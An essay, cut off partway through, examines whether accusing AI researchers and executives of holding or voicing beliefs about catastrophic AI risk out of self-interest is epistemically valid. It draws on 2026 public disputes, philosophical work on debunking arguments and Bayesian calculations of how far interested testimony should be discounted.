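# Whether interest-based explanations of AI researchers' beliefs about catastrophic risk are epistemically valid

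## What is claimed when a belief about AI risk is put down to self-interest?

An interest-based explanation of a belief is the claim that someone holds or voices the belief because it serves an interest, not because of the evidence. An interest is anything a person or group stands to gain or lose when people hold or voice the belief, such as money, a career, status, attention or power. Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Warners believe this risk is serious, while sceptics believe it is negligible or overstated. Both camps use interest-based explanations against each other.

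### The accusations of September 2026

The exchange intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, with a post saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, called for slower development.

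Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, replied on Bloomberg TV that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes", by which he meant publicity and influence over regulation (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, traces this view to Ng's statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, where he argued that big firms spread alarm to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. He also put the odds of human extinction from AI at roughly one in 10 million over a century. The investor Steve Eisman, known for his bet on the 2008 crash, told CNBC that the AI companies have no lasting protection against competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", as Asianet Newsable reported.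 The computer scientist Cal Newport had already criticized such "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies* in June, after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared the report to a hypothetical Ford white paper announcing that the company's pickup trucks might soon burst into flames.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on CBS that the warnings about AI risk made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He immediately added that he did not know what the motives were (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

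The accusers can be accused of self-interest too. Nvidia sells the chips that power much of the AI industry's expansion, and a slowdown would threaten its sales. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* puts the company's market value, which grew with the AI boom, above $5 trillion. Landymore wrote in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* that Huang has sometimes promoted AI harder than the AI companies do, to "keep the gravy train going". Mark Zuckerberg, who argues that competition and liability already give developers enough reason to be careful, runs Meta, which builds its own AI models. Ng founded AI Fund, a firm that starts and finances AI companies. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and is not worried about AI risk, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not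 A Corporate Plot*.

Amodei has also made the charge against the industry as a whole, telling CBS that it had for too long "lied to people about the fact that this technology had risks". Early in 2026, Huang had called the intentions of executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* quotes his reasoning that "they're obviously CEOs, they're obviously companies, and obviously they're advocating for themselves". The same reasoning applies to Huang, who is also a CEO advocating for his own company.

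Critics of people who warn about AI risk disagree about what the companies want. Eisman thinks they want regulation. Huang told CBS that they are "not asking for more laws" and want relief from existing ones. Yet a few months earlier, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*, he had asked whether people took such scenarios to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". If the same warnings can be read as a bid for more law or for less, the critics are probably inferring the motive from the warnings, without separate evidence of it. Ng's description of a PR wave has a similar weakness. It suggests a campaign, but Constantin notes that her outlet's reporting on the posts that followed Coxon's found imitation and no coordination.

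### Four claims in one accusation

People use words such as "hype", "PR" and "ulterior reasons" to make at least four different claims about a speaker. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they have different consequences.

One possible claim is **insincerity**, that the speaker does not believe what he says. Eisman's word "manufacture" implies this about people who warn of the danger, and Amodei's "lied" implies it about an industry that played the danger down. Newport leaves open whether the companies are sincere. He argues that if they believe their products might destroy the species, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few stockholders.

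Continuing to build AI does not prove that a person doubts it is dangerous. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) gives two reasons why someone might keep building something he thinks could wipe out humanity: someone else will build it if he does not, and if it does not kill him it may make him immortal. Both reasons may be bad, and an executive may even find them convincing because of his stake in the company. In that case, self-interest has distorted his opinion about what he is entitled to do, but his opinion that AI is dangerous may have a different source.

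If someone who warns about AI risk is insincere, the warning is no longer evidence of what a well-informed person thinks, and listeners should set it aside. But the insincerity does not change the size of the danger. A liar can say something true by accident, and other people may hold the same view honestly.

**Motivated reasoning** is sincere reasoning that bends towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men who create machines beyond ordinary comprehension, and did it so well "that they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account, the alarm is sincere but rests on a flattering myth. The Algorithmic Bridge's *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, a response to a May 2023 public statement on extinction risk, also denies that the leading figures warning about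 AI are lying. It argues that they want a place in history, with money and influence as means to it.

Hardly anyone wants AI to kill them, so explaining a belief in catastrophic risk by self-interest requires some other desire that the danger satisfies, usually the desire to be important. It is easier to find a motive for scepticism. Researchers who came to think the danger serious might have to give up enjoyable, well-paid work, so they have a reason to hope that it is not serious.

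If motivated reasoning is at work, the speaker believes what he says, so his honesty does not rule out bias. His conclusion may still be correct, but his confidence no longer matches the strength of his evidence, and he has as much reason as his listeners to recheck the argument.

A **selection effect** is a pattern of belief in a group that comes from who joins, stays or gets hired, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The history that Astral Codex Ten cites against the idea of a corporate plot can serve as an example. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei and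 other members of OpenAI's safety faction later left to found Anthropic.

These dates are strong evidence against the idea that the value of their companies first gave these men the belief, since the belief came earlier. They do not rule out a wish for attention in 2013, or a later stake that sustained a belief which would otherwise have faded. The dates fit selection very well. People who already feared AI founded Anthropic, and people who shared the fear had a reason to apply there, so we would expect a high level of alarm among its staff even if nobody changed their mind after arriving. Selection can also reduce alarm at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, because worried people stay away or leave.

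Selection reduces the evidential weight of the number of people who hold a belief, without implying that any of them reasoned badly. A hundred alarmed employees at a company that attracts alarmed people do not amount to a hundred independent judgements, and the same applies to calm employees at a company that attracts calm people. The size of the reduction depends on why they joined. Their presence carries some information about the arguments if they joined after studying them carefully, but very little if they joined because their friends had.

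One possible claim is that the belief is useful to the company, regardless of who holds it or why. Serazio, a professor of communication, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", though he allows that the risks may be real. He argues that companies with enormous valuations need buyers and investors to think their technology is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Ng made a similar point about investors to an audience in New Delhi in October, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), but he treated the benefit as a motive as well as an effect.

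Whether the belief is useful is open to dispute. Smith imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith would show the man out and call the FBI. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* proposes a test. If talk of extinction served the interests of the large technology companies, their executives ought to be among its keenest promoters. Huang and Zuckerberg plainly are not, which counts against a general industry motive, although talk that hurts a chipmaker might still help a company that develops models.

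Proving that a belief benefits someone does not by itself explain why people hold it. An umbrella seller, for example, gains from a forecast of rain without having influenced the forecast. A critic who explains a belief by its benefits must also identify a mechanism. A company might promote employees who voice the useful belief, or its founders might accept the belief more easily because they benefit from it. The first is a claim about selection and the second is a claim about motivated reasoning, and the critic needs evidence for whichever one they make.

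### Belief and statement, employee and employer

Interests can affect what people say differently from what they think. A company may persuade a worried employee to keep quiet without making him less worried. *How could AI produce catastrophe, and what can prevent that?* (Zuesse, 2026) reproduces, from a CNN interview, a passage of Coxon's resignation posts in which he said that many executives and senior researchers at the AI companies soften their wording for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's account of conversations with people he did not name. If it is accurate, though, the companies' public statements understate the alarm inside them, whereas the charge of insincerity requires them to overstate it. Counting public statements on either side is therefore a poor way to measure belief.

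It also matters whose interest a critic has in mind. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* distinguishes the interests of AI companies from those of their employees. It argues that employees' warnings are bad marketing for the companies, because they add to demands for pauses and hearings when the companies need growth to justify their valuations. An employee who resigns, however, benefits from the publicity and can expect podcast appearances, a book deal and perhaps a job with a lobby group. Big Technology adds that this "doesn't invalidate the warnings".

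Anyone who says that a belief "serves their interests" has to say whose interests and which ones, because one person's interests can conflict. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, so speaking brings him fame, but his shares would be worth more if nobody listened. For Huang, who founded the company he runs, his own interests are nearly the same as the company's.

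### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Even if a critic shows that a stake in the outcome caused a belief, it does not follow that the belief is false. Inferring that a belief is false merely from how it arose is called the genetic fallacy. Neither Nvidia's revenue nor Anthropic's need for investors determines whether AI is dangerous. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* argues that whether chief executives want to drum up hype or look like the good guys does not "bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who themselves warn about AI risk.

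The classic complaint about this way of arguing comes from the writer C. S. Lewis, who named it "Bulverism" in an essay of the 1940s, after a founder he invented, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent, because he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain what led to the mistake.

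Lewis objected to explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are wrong. If a man says he has a large bank balance and someone suspects wishful thinking, the way to find out is to go through the accounts. There is no point in asking why he got the sums wrong until they turn out to be wrong.

In his remark on CBS, Huang reasons as Bulver does. He takes it as given that the warnings make no sense, then infers a motive. Strictly, this is not the genetic fallacy, which infers that a belief is false from the motive for holding it. A person warning about AI risk who answers Huang only by citing Nvidia's share price makes the same mistake as Bulver. Ng does better, because he also argues about AI itself. He compares it to aviation, where engineers made aircraft controllable by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Someone who warns about AI risk can answer him by asking whether a serious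 loss of control would leave anyone the chance to fix it.

In Lewis's example, anyone with the bank statements can do the sums, but the AI dispute has no comparable check. Big Technology calls the risk of extinction from AI "completely unquantifiable", and ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, asks how reasonable the fears of catastrophe are and answers "No one knows." Most people who have to form a view cannot check the arguments about future machines, so they rely on people who seem to understand them, nearly all of whom have something to gain or lose. This makes motives hard to ignore and raises three questions. If an interest-based explanation is correct, does it show that the belief is false, that the believer lacks justification for it, or only that the believer's word should carry less weight? What evidence would prove that the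 interest caused the belief, when usually all anyone can see is that the two go together? And can people who explain their opponents' beliefs this way apply the same rule to themselves and still have reason to keep their own beliefs?

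## Can the origin of a belief show that it is unjustified?

A stake in the outcome may leave someone without good reason for a belief about AI, but it does not make the belief false. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief loses its justification because what caused it has no suitable connection with the truth. The philosopher Queloz points out that debunking something means discrediting it, which need not involve showing that it is false.

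### The debunking argument in steps

*An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke, 2021) begins with the example of Nysha, who reads in a book about Namibia that monarch butterflies live there, and believes it. She then learns that the author invented the contents to publish a book, and had never been to Namibia, read about it, seen photographs of it or spoken to anyone who had been there. Nysha should give up her belief, although there may well be monarchs in Namibia.

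Her case has a general form, in which p stands for whatever the person believes:

1. Process C caused the person's belief that p.
2. C has no suitable connection with whether p is true.
3. Anyone who learns both of these things about her belief is no longer justified in holding it, unless she has independent support for p.
4. This person has learned them, and she has no independent support.
5. Therefore she is no longer justified in believing p.

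In Nysha's case, C is reading an invented book. In the dispute about AI, C might be a wish to keep a well-paid job or to matter in history.

Any loss of justification comes from learning about the belief's origin. Korman and Locke's principle is that a belief's justification is undermined when the believer is not rationally permitted to think that the belief has the right connection with the facts. They add that a person may doubt the connection irrationally, in which case she ought to drop the doubt and keep the belief. Jensen Huang's televised remark about "ulterior reasons" gave warners no information about what had caused their beliefs, so a warner who felt shaken by it would have no reason to change her mind.

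Independent support can also keep the belief justified. If a friend who studies butterflies in Namibia has told Nysha the same thing, she can no longer rely on the book, but she can still rely on her friend's testimony.

### Undercutting and rebutting

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without being evidence that it is false. A successful debunking argument provides only an undercutting defeater.

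Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, give the example of Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that half of all students are good, and that in an ordinary class 90 per cent of good students get an A, as do 20 per cent of the others. Bob's A then raises the probability that he is a good student from 50 per cent to about 82 per cent. In Alice's class everyone gets an A, so the grade is no evidence of which group Bob is in, and the probability returns to 50 per cent. It does not drop below 50 because Carlos has learned nothing bad about Bob. A transcript full of failed courses would be a rebutting defeater and push the probability lower.

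To give evidence that the belief is false, a debunker would have to show that C tends to produce false beliefs. If Alice gave As only to weak students, Bob's A would be evidence that he is a weak student. But interests seldom work this way. A salary pushes a person's opinion in the same direction whether or not the opinion is true, so its influence is not evidence for or against the opinion.

Debunking either the sceptics or the warners therefore does not establish the other side's view of catastrophic risk. If someone showed that Andrew Ng's business interests alone produced his estimate of a one in 10 million chance of human extinction, he would not have to adopt a warner's estimate. He could not keep his own either, because an extremely low probability needs support as much as a high one does. He would have to reassess the risk using whatever evidence remained.

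### Which origins matter

Every belief has causes, and most of them do not undermine its justification. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, observes that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because she exists, has the concepts of Paris and France, and was taught that Paris is the capital. None of this gives her a reason to doubt the belief. As she uses the term, it is a genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false or unjustified only because its origin is contingent.

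Other origins clearly undermine a belief. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* describes two men who seem to remember eating a durian, a large tropical fruit, for breakfast. A trusted friend tells one of them that she saw him eat it. The other's friend tells him that he took a drug that reliably produces vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. Both have learned what caused their belief, but only the man who took the drug should stop believing it. A theory of debunking has to explain this difference, so it has to specify what a "suitable connection with the truth" is.

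One proposal is that a belief must be sensitive, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. The drugged man would seem to remember eating a durian whether or not he had, so his belief is insensitive. Critics of interested belief often have something like this in mind when they say that an executive would think his product safe no matter what.

Srinivasan shows why many philosophers reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. A person who believes he is not a brain in a vat would still believe it if he were one, fed false experiences. His belief is therefore insensitive, and if knowledge requires sensitivity, he does not know that it is true. If he also knows whatever he can deduce from what he knows, then he cannot know that he has hands, because he could deduce from this that he is not a handless brain in a vat. Requiring sensitivity would rule out so much knowledge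 that it would not single out the beliefs of people with a stake in them.

Beliefs about AI catastrophe are especially prone to this problem. Suppose an AI system will escape human control in 2035 because of a flaw that no present test can detect. Today's evidence would look the same, and a careful sceptic with no money in the industry would still be a sceptic. Her belief is insensitive even though no interest influenced it. The belief of someone who warns of catastrophe is insensitive too if they would still hold it when some undiscovered fact made AI systems harmless.

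Korman and Locke look for the missing connection in what explains the belief. On the simplest version of their approach, a belief loses its justification if the believer is not entitled to think that the fact in question helps explain why she holds it. This version gives the right result for Nysha, since Namibian butterflies had no part in what the author wrote. But Korman and Locke reject it because it would also make Sonny's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow unjustified, as tomorrow's sunrise cannot explain what he thinks today. It would make every forecast about AI unjustified for the same reason, whoever made it.

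They had earlier proposed that a fact from the same domain would be enough. Past sunrises explain Sonny's belief and are in the same domain as tomorrow's sunrise. But any fact belongs to many domains. As *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* points out, the drugged man's belief about his breakfast is a belief about himself, and the fact that he took the drug is also about himself. On a lenient reading, his belief therefore passes. So would the belief of a researcher whose pay had shaped her view of AI companies, since her pay is also a fact about AI companies.

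Korman and Locke gave up this version for another, which Bourget and Mendelovici restate. A belief loses its justification if the believer learns that no single fact meets three conditions: it helps to explain her belief, she treats it as a reason for the belief, and it really does support the belief. Past sunrises meet all three for Sonny. A salary does not, because nobody offers her own pay as a reason to think that AI is safe, and it would be a bad reason if she did. Korman and Locke count partial explanations, so a salary can be one cause of a belief without debunking it, as long as a good reason is another. A critic who wants to debunk a researcher's belief in this way has to show that the researcher's reasons did not help to cause it, which is much harder than showing that her pay did.

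Bourget and Mendelovici object that even this requires too much of a belief's history. They imagine Gabby, who was a child and had never heard of Gala apples when a random cosmic event made her believe that ripe ones are red. The event also fixed the belief so firmly that no later experience could strengthen or weaken it. As an adult, she sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, and they are red. When she learns about the cosmic event, she has no reason to doubt the apples' colour, because she has seen them, even though seeing them did not affect her belief. Her condition is odd, but the case shows that evidence can support a belief well without having produced it.

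They conclude that a belief's origin does not matter in itself, and that a justification fails when the believer learns that it is no more likely to be true if her belief is true than if it is false. For example, Bob's A stops supporting Carlos's belief that Bob is a good student once Carlos learns that Alice is as likely to give an A to a weak student as to a good one. This test is useful in the AI dispute because applying it means examining what the believer relies on and whether that would look different if she were wrong. The test also allows for degrees. An interest that slightly distorts a researcher's judgement makes that judgement a slightly poorer guide, but leaves her with some of the support she had.

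### Is there anything special about origins?

In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), the philosopher Roger White examined several ways of arguing from the cause of a belief to a reason for doubting it, and similarly found that the cause alone gives little reason for doubt. When pointing out the cause does seem to cast doubt on a belief, there is usually a more familiar reason for doubt, such as evidence that a method is unreliable or disagreement with people who are equally well placed to judge.

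In a well-known example, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Oxford, as he had, generally accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while people who had studied at Harvard generally rejected it. He had reason to think that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. On a view like White's, Cohen should be troubled because able people who know the arguments disagree with him, and he would have the same worry if they had all gone to Oxford and still disagreed.

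Well-informed people disagree about catastrophic risk, which gives each of them some reason for doubt regardless of who pays them. Knowing who pays them can still help, because disagreement alone does not show who is more likely to be mistaken, and a known bias on one side would be some evidence about that. This is consistent with White's argument, in which a bias counts as ordinary evidence of unreliability.

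Katia Vavova, a philosopher who has written on evolutionary debunking and what she calls irrelevant influences, states the condition more exactly. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) she argues that a person must lower her confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the disputed belief or on the reasoning behind it. This principle requires positive evidence of error, and it is easy to confuse with a much more demanding one, that a person must have independent proof of her own reliability. Nobody can meet that demand for all her beliefs at once, because she would have to use some of her faculties to check the others.

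A researcher gets such evidence from learning that people in her position tend to err in the direction that suits their employer, but not from learning only that an AI company pays her salary. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe against the outcome, so evidence of this tendency would have to come from elsewhere, such as fields in which paid experts made judgements and the truth later came out.

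Vavova and Korman and Locke disagree about what a person may rely on when she examines her own beliefs. Korman and Locke describe a woman who learns that her belief in a Creator of All Things is a by-product of evolution. She replies that the Creator also made evolution, and so is part of the explanation of her belief. They accept this reply because forbidding her to use the belief would assume that it has already lost its justification. Vavova's independence requirement is stricter, and it seems the better rule for someone with an interest in what she believes. A sceptic about AI risk might reason that AI is safe, that she believes it is safe, and that her salary has therefore led her to the right answer. This reasoning doesn't show her whether her salary tends to lead her to true beliefs. Even under Korman and Locke's more permissive rule, she has not shown that the safety of AI explains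 her belief, only that her belief is correct if AI is safe.

Srinivasan does not accept that we can dismiss a belief's origins just because the arguments from them need disputed premises. One of the five such arguments she examines says that a person's judgements can be explained without mentioning their truth, that judgements which can be explained this way are unjustified, and that the person's judgements are therefore unjustified. She notes that the first premise may assume what it is meant to prove. Someone could claim that her belief that there is a computer in front of her comes entirely from the state of her brain, but she would answer that the computer caused the brain state. Similarly, if a critic says that status completely explains a researcher's alarm about AI, the researcher can answer that he was alarmed by what AI systems did. A critic who leaves this out of the explanation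 assumes from the start that the systems gave no cause for alarm.

Srinivasan argues against sceptics about philosophical judgement in general. She thinks they undermine their own premises, but she doesn't think this is enough to dismiss them. Their conclusion may be true even if they can't justify it by their own standards. They may also have shown that other people's own standards count against their beliefs. Someone who thinks bias discredits a belief, and who finds that bias in themselves, can't resolve the problem by pointing to a flaw in their accuser's theory of knowledge.

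### "That is just what they want you to believe"

Most people's beliefs about AI come from what others tell them, so the interests that matter may be those of whoever controls the message. Olsson Yaouzis (2018), in *That is just what they want you to believe*, defends a version of the complaint that the rich and powerful shape public opinion to suit themselves. The essay's subtitle calls it "a modest defence of Marxist paranoia". In outline, his argument goes like this:

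1. The economic elite want you to believe p.
2. What they want is part of the causal explanation of why you believe it.
3. You believe p on the strength of testimony, that is, because others told you.
4. This explanation is evidence that your belief is not safe, meaning that you could easily have been mistaken.
5. A belief that is not safe is not knowledge.
6. You should therefore lower your confidence in p.

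Like any explanation of a belief by its benefits, the second step needs a mechanism, but the mechanism can work without secret orders. If a newspaper's owner appoints editors who share his opinions, they can write sincerely and readers will still get his view, whether or not it is correct.

The step about safety is more doubtful. Korman and Locke give a counterexample that involves an interested source. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because an informant told him that mathematicians have proved it. He then learns that the informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing about any proof but spread the claim to profit from the conjecture's good reputation. The society targeted Fred, and it never fails to persuade its targets. Learning this should lead Fred to give up his belief. Yet from his point of view the belief seems safe, because a mathematical truth could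 not easily have been false and the society would have convinced him in any case. So a lack of safety cannot be the whole reason interested testimony is a poor ground for belief. The explanationist answer fits Fred's case better, since nothing that led the society to make its claim had any bearing on whether the theorem was true.

Olsson Yaouzis's conclusion survives this objection if something other than safety can support the fourth step. He concludes only that confidence in p should fall, which is compatible with p being true, and he applies the argument only to beliefs that rest on testimony. How far confidence should fall depends on how the speaker's interest affects what they say.

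The argument's first step is doubtful when applied to AI, because members of the economic elite have different interests. Nvidia gains if the public thinks the danger is exaggerated. Some critics say that AI developers gain if the public thinks the danger is real, while others say that talk of danger is bad for business. A reader who took her scepticism from Huang and a reader who took her alarm from Dario Amodei should each be less confident if she discovers that his interests shaped what he said. Neither should treat such a discovery about the other's source as support for her own view.

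### A researcher and her salary

Suppose that a researcher at an AI company believes that catastrophic risk is negligible. She then sees a survey in which people who get a larger share of their income from AI companies tend to give lower estimates of the risk. This imaginary survey gives her the kind of information that critics often claim to have.

She has not yet learned what caused her belief. If she was already a sceptic as a student, and the company hired her partly because she was not worried, her belief explains her salary. In that case the survey gives her no reason to doubt her original grounds, though she should be less impressed that her colleagues agree with her. Better-paid people may also be less worried because they work more closely with the systems and have learned something reassuring about them.

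Suppose instead that she finds from her old notes that she put the risk at 10 per cent before she received shares in the company and at less than 1 per cent a year later. She recorded no new argument or experiment in between. She now has better evidence that the shares changed her mind. If her only ground for the lower figure is that it feels right after long experience, that feeling gives it little support, because the shares would probably have produced the feeling whether the risk was large or small. She should give up the lower figure, or at least hold it much less firmly. She need not conclude that the risk is 10 per cent, since her earlier estimate may have had no better basis.

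The same problem can arise for a researcher who warns of catastrophe. If she works at a charity whose donors fear catastrophe, she might find that her estimate of the risk rose after the charity hired her, and that nothing in her notes explains the change. Her salary would then undercut her higher estimate, just as the shares undercut the other researcher's low one.

Suppose instead that the sceptic can argue that the risk is negligible because present methods detect dangerous behaviour before a system can do serious harm, and will go on doing so as systems improve. Other people can then check whether the methods work and are likely to keep working. A reader who has checked these claims no longer relies on the researcher's judgement, so her shares have no bearing on whether the reader's belief is justified. This is a more ordinary version of Gabby's situation, because the evidence can support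 the conclusion even if something else led the researcher to adopt it.

Checking the argument helps the researcher less than it helps her readers, because her interest may have affected the judgement she would use to check it. By Vavova's standard, she needs an assessment that does not depend on that judgement. Colleagues who hold similar shares can find errors in a calculation, but they may be inclined to accept the same convenient assumption. It would be a more useful check if a competent person who warns of catastrophic risk went through the argument and conceded that the detection methods work.

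Publication also doesn't remove all of the influence of interest. A reader can examine the argument she wrote down, but not the objections she never looked for because she was content with her answer. Other laboratories can check her claim that today's methods catch dangerous behaviour by repeating the test, but her claim that such methods will work on far more capable systems is a forecast, which is harder to check. If the forecast rests on her sense of what is likely, a reader has to rely on her judgement, and the shares matter again.

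## How far should an interested speaker's word be discounted?

A listener who cannot check a researcher's forecast has to treat it as testimony. She then needs to know how much more likely the researcher would be to make the forecast if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs given evidence, uses that ratio to calculate how far the testimony should change her belief. The numbers below are invented, but the discount would depend on the speaker's motive in the same way with real ones.

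### One warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that catastrophic risk from AI is serious. She asks a disinterested but fallible expert, who either warns that the risk is serious or denies it. He warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.2 if it is not, so his warning is four times as probable if the risk is serious. This factor of four is called the likelihood ratio. The listener multiplies her initial odds of 1 to 9 by 4 to get new odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent.

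Now suppose the expert gains from warning. With probability q, he warns out of self-interest, whatever the truth is. Otherwise he judges as the disinterested expert does. If q is 0.5, he warns with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious (0.5 plus half of 0.8) and 0.6 if it is not (0.5 plus half of 0.2).

| q | Probability of a warning if the risk is serious | Probability of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after the warning |
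|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Even a small q makes the expert's warning much weaker evidence. A q of 0.1 hardly changes how often he warns of a real danger, because he would usually have done so anyway, but it raises his false alarms from 20 in 100 to 28 in 100.

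Whether an interested expert is lying or has talked himself into the belief makes no difference to the listener, so q covers both cases. A selection effect can have the same result. If a company hires only alarmed people, a reporter who questions one of its employees will hear alarm whether or not it is warranted, so q is 1.

When q is 1, the listener is back at 10 per cent, where she started. The discount cannot take her lower, however strong the motive, because the motive is only an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support the speaker's word gives the claim but is not evidence that the claim is false.

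Her probability can fall if she had already counted the testimony. Suppose she thought the expert was disinterested, raised her probability from 10 to 31 per cent, and then learned that he would have warned in any case. She should return to 10 per cent. This only reverses an increase that his warning did not justify, although it looks like a large move towards scepticism. People who have read about AI for years may find this correction hard to make because they no longer know how much each source contributed to their opinion.

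A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the risk is not serious. Such cases are possible in principle. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes scenarios in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a rational voter's good opinion of him. A critic might make a similar case about AI by trying to show that companies talk about catastrophe mainly when their systems are too weak to impress investors in any other way.

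The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. A disinterested expert's denial lowers the listener's probability of danger from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent. If there is a 0.5 chance that interest alone would lead the expert to deny the danger, his denial lowers it only to 6.9 per cent. If he would deny the danger whatever the truth, it stays at 10 per cent.

The philosopher Guerrero asks whether a listener's position is hopeless when every available expert may be biased or have aims that differ from hers. In this model her position is not hopeless as long as q is below 1, and an interested expert can even be the better one to ask. An outsider who has no stake and knows little might warn with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not, which gives his warning a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An insider who judges correctly 95 per cent of the time when he is honest, but has a 0.5 chance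 of warning from interest, has a ratio of almost 1.9. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader's similar choice between a well-informed but biased adviser and a less informed one who shares the leader's aims. They find that the leader drops the informed adviser once the bias becomes large enough.

### Statements against interest

Suppose that the expert works for a company that profits when people think AI is safe, and has a 0.5 chance of denying the danger whatever the truth. If he warns anyway, his interest cannot be the reason. His interest halves his chance of warning, to 0.4 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not. A warning is still four times as likely if the risk is serious, so the listener should raise her estimate from 10 per cent to 31 per cent, as she would for a disinterested expert. By the same reasoning, a denial from someone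 who gains by warning should lower her estimate from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, as a disinterested expert's denial would.

In the model so far, a statement against interest deserves exactly as much weight as a disinterested one, though people often feel it deserves more. It would deserve more if the expert's interest made him demand stronger evidence before warning. If he warned with probability 0.4 when the risk was serious but only 0.02 when it was not, the ratio would be 20, and his warning would raise the listener's probability of serious risk to 69 per cent. She would need a reason to think his standard of evidence was that high, such as a record of dismissing weaker alarms.

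One reason for caution about statements against a speaker's interest is that listeners tend to examine them less closely. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, review earlier studies in which people trusted a speaker more, and thought less about his arguments, when he took an unexpected position. Their own research suggests that this happens only when the position goes against the speaker's individual self-interest. Listeners may therefore scrutinize a bad argument less when it comes from a defector than when it comes from a loyal employee.

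A speaker can also gain by appearing to speak against interest. Chung and Harbaugh (2018), in *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts*, ran an experiment in which an expert recommended one of two actions, like a salesperson with two products, and earned nothing if the listener took neither. When listeners knew that the expert earned more from one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it. When listeners were unsure about the expert's incentives, biased experts lied even more, and unbiased experts recommended the action that a biased expert would not favor, even when it was worse, to avoid looking biased. Listeners did not seem to allow for this enough.

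A researcher whom the public suspects of profiting from alarm has a similar reason to play the danger down. Jacob Coxon describes something like this when he claims that executives soften their wording "to sound sensible". Suppose a speaker has a 0.5 chance of warning from interest, a 0.2 chance of denying the danger to seem sober, and a 0.3 chance of giving his honest judgement. His denial now lowers the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to only 6.2 per cent, instead of 2.7, and his warning raises it to only 13 per cent. Opposing interests therefore make both his warning and his denial less informative, rather than cancelling each other out.

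Before treating a resignation or a leak as a statement against interest, a listener has to weigh the audience the speaker may gain against the salary he gives up.

### Five signatures

Public statements about AI usually have many signatories. Suppose that five experts issue a warning, each with a q of 0.5. If their motives are independent (one wants to sell a book, another to please a donor) and each reaches his own judgement, the listener multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each expert, which raises her probability from 10 per cent to 46 per cent.

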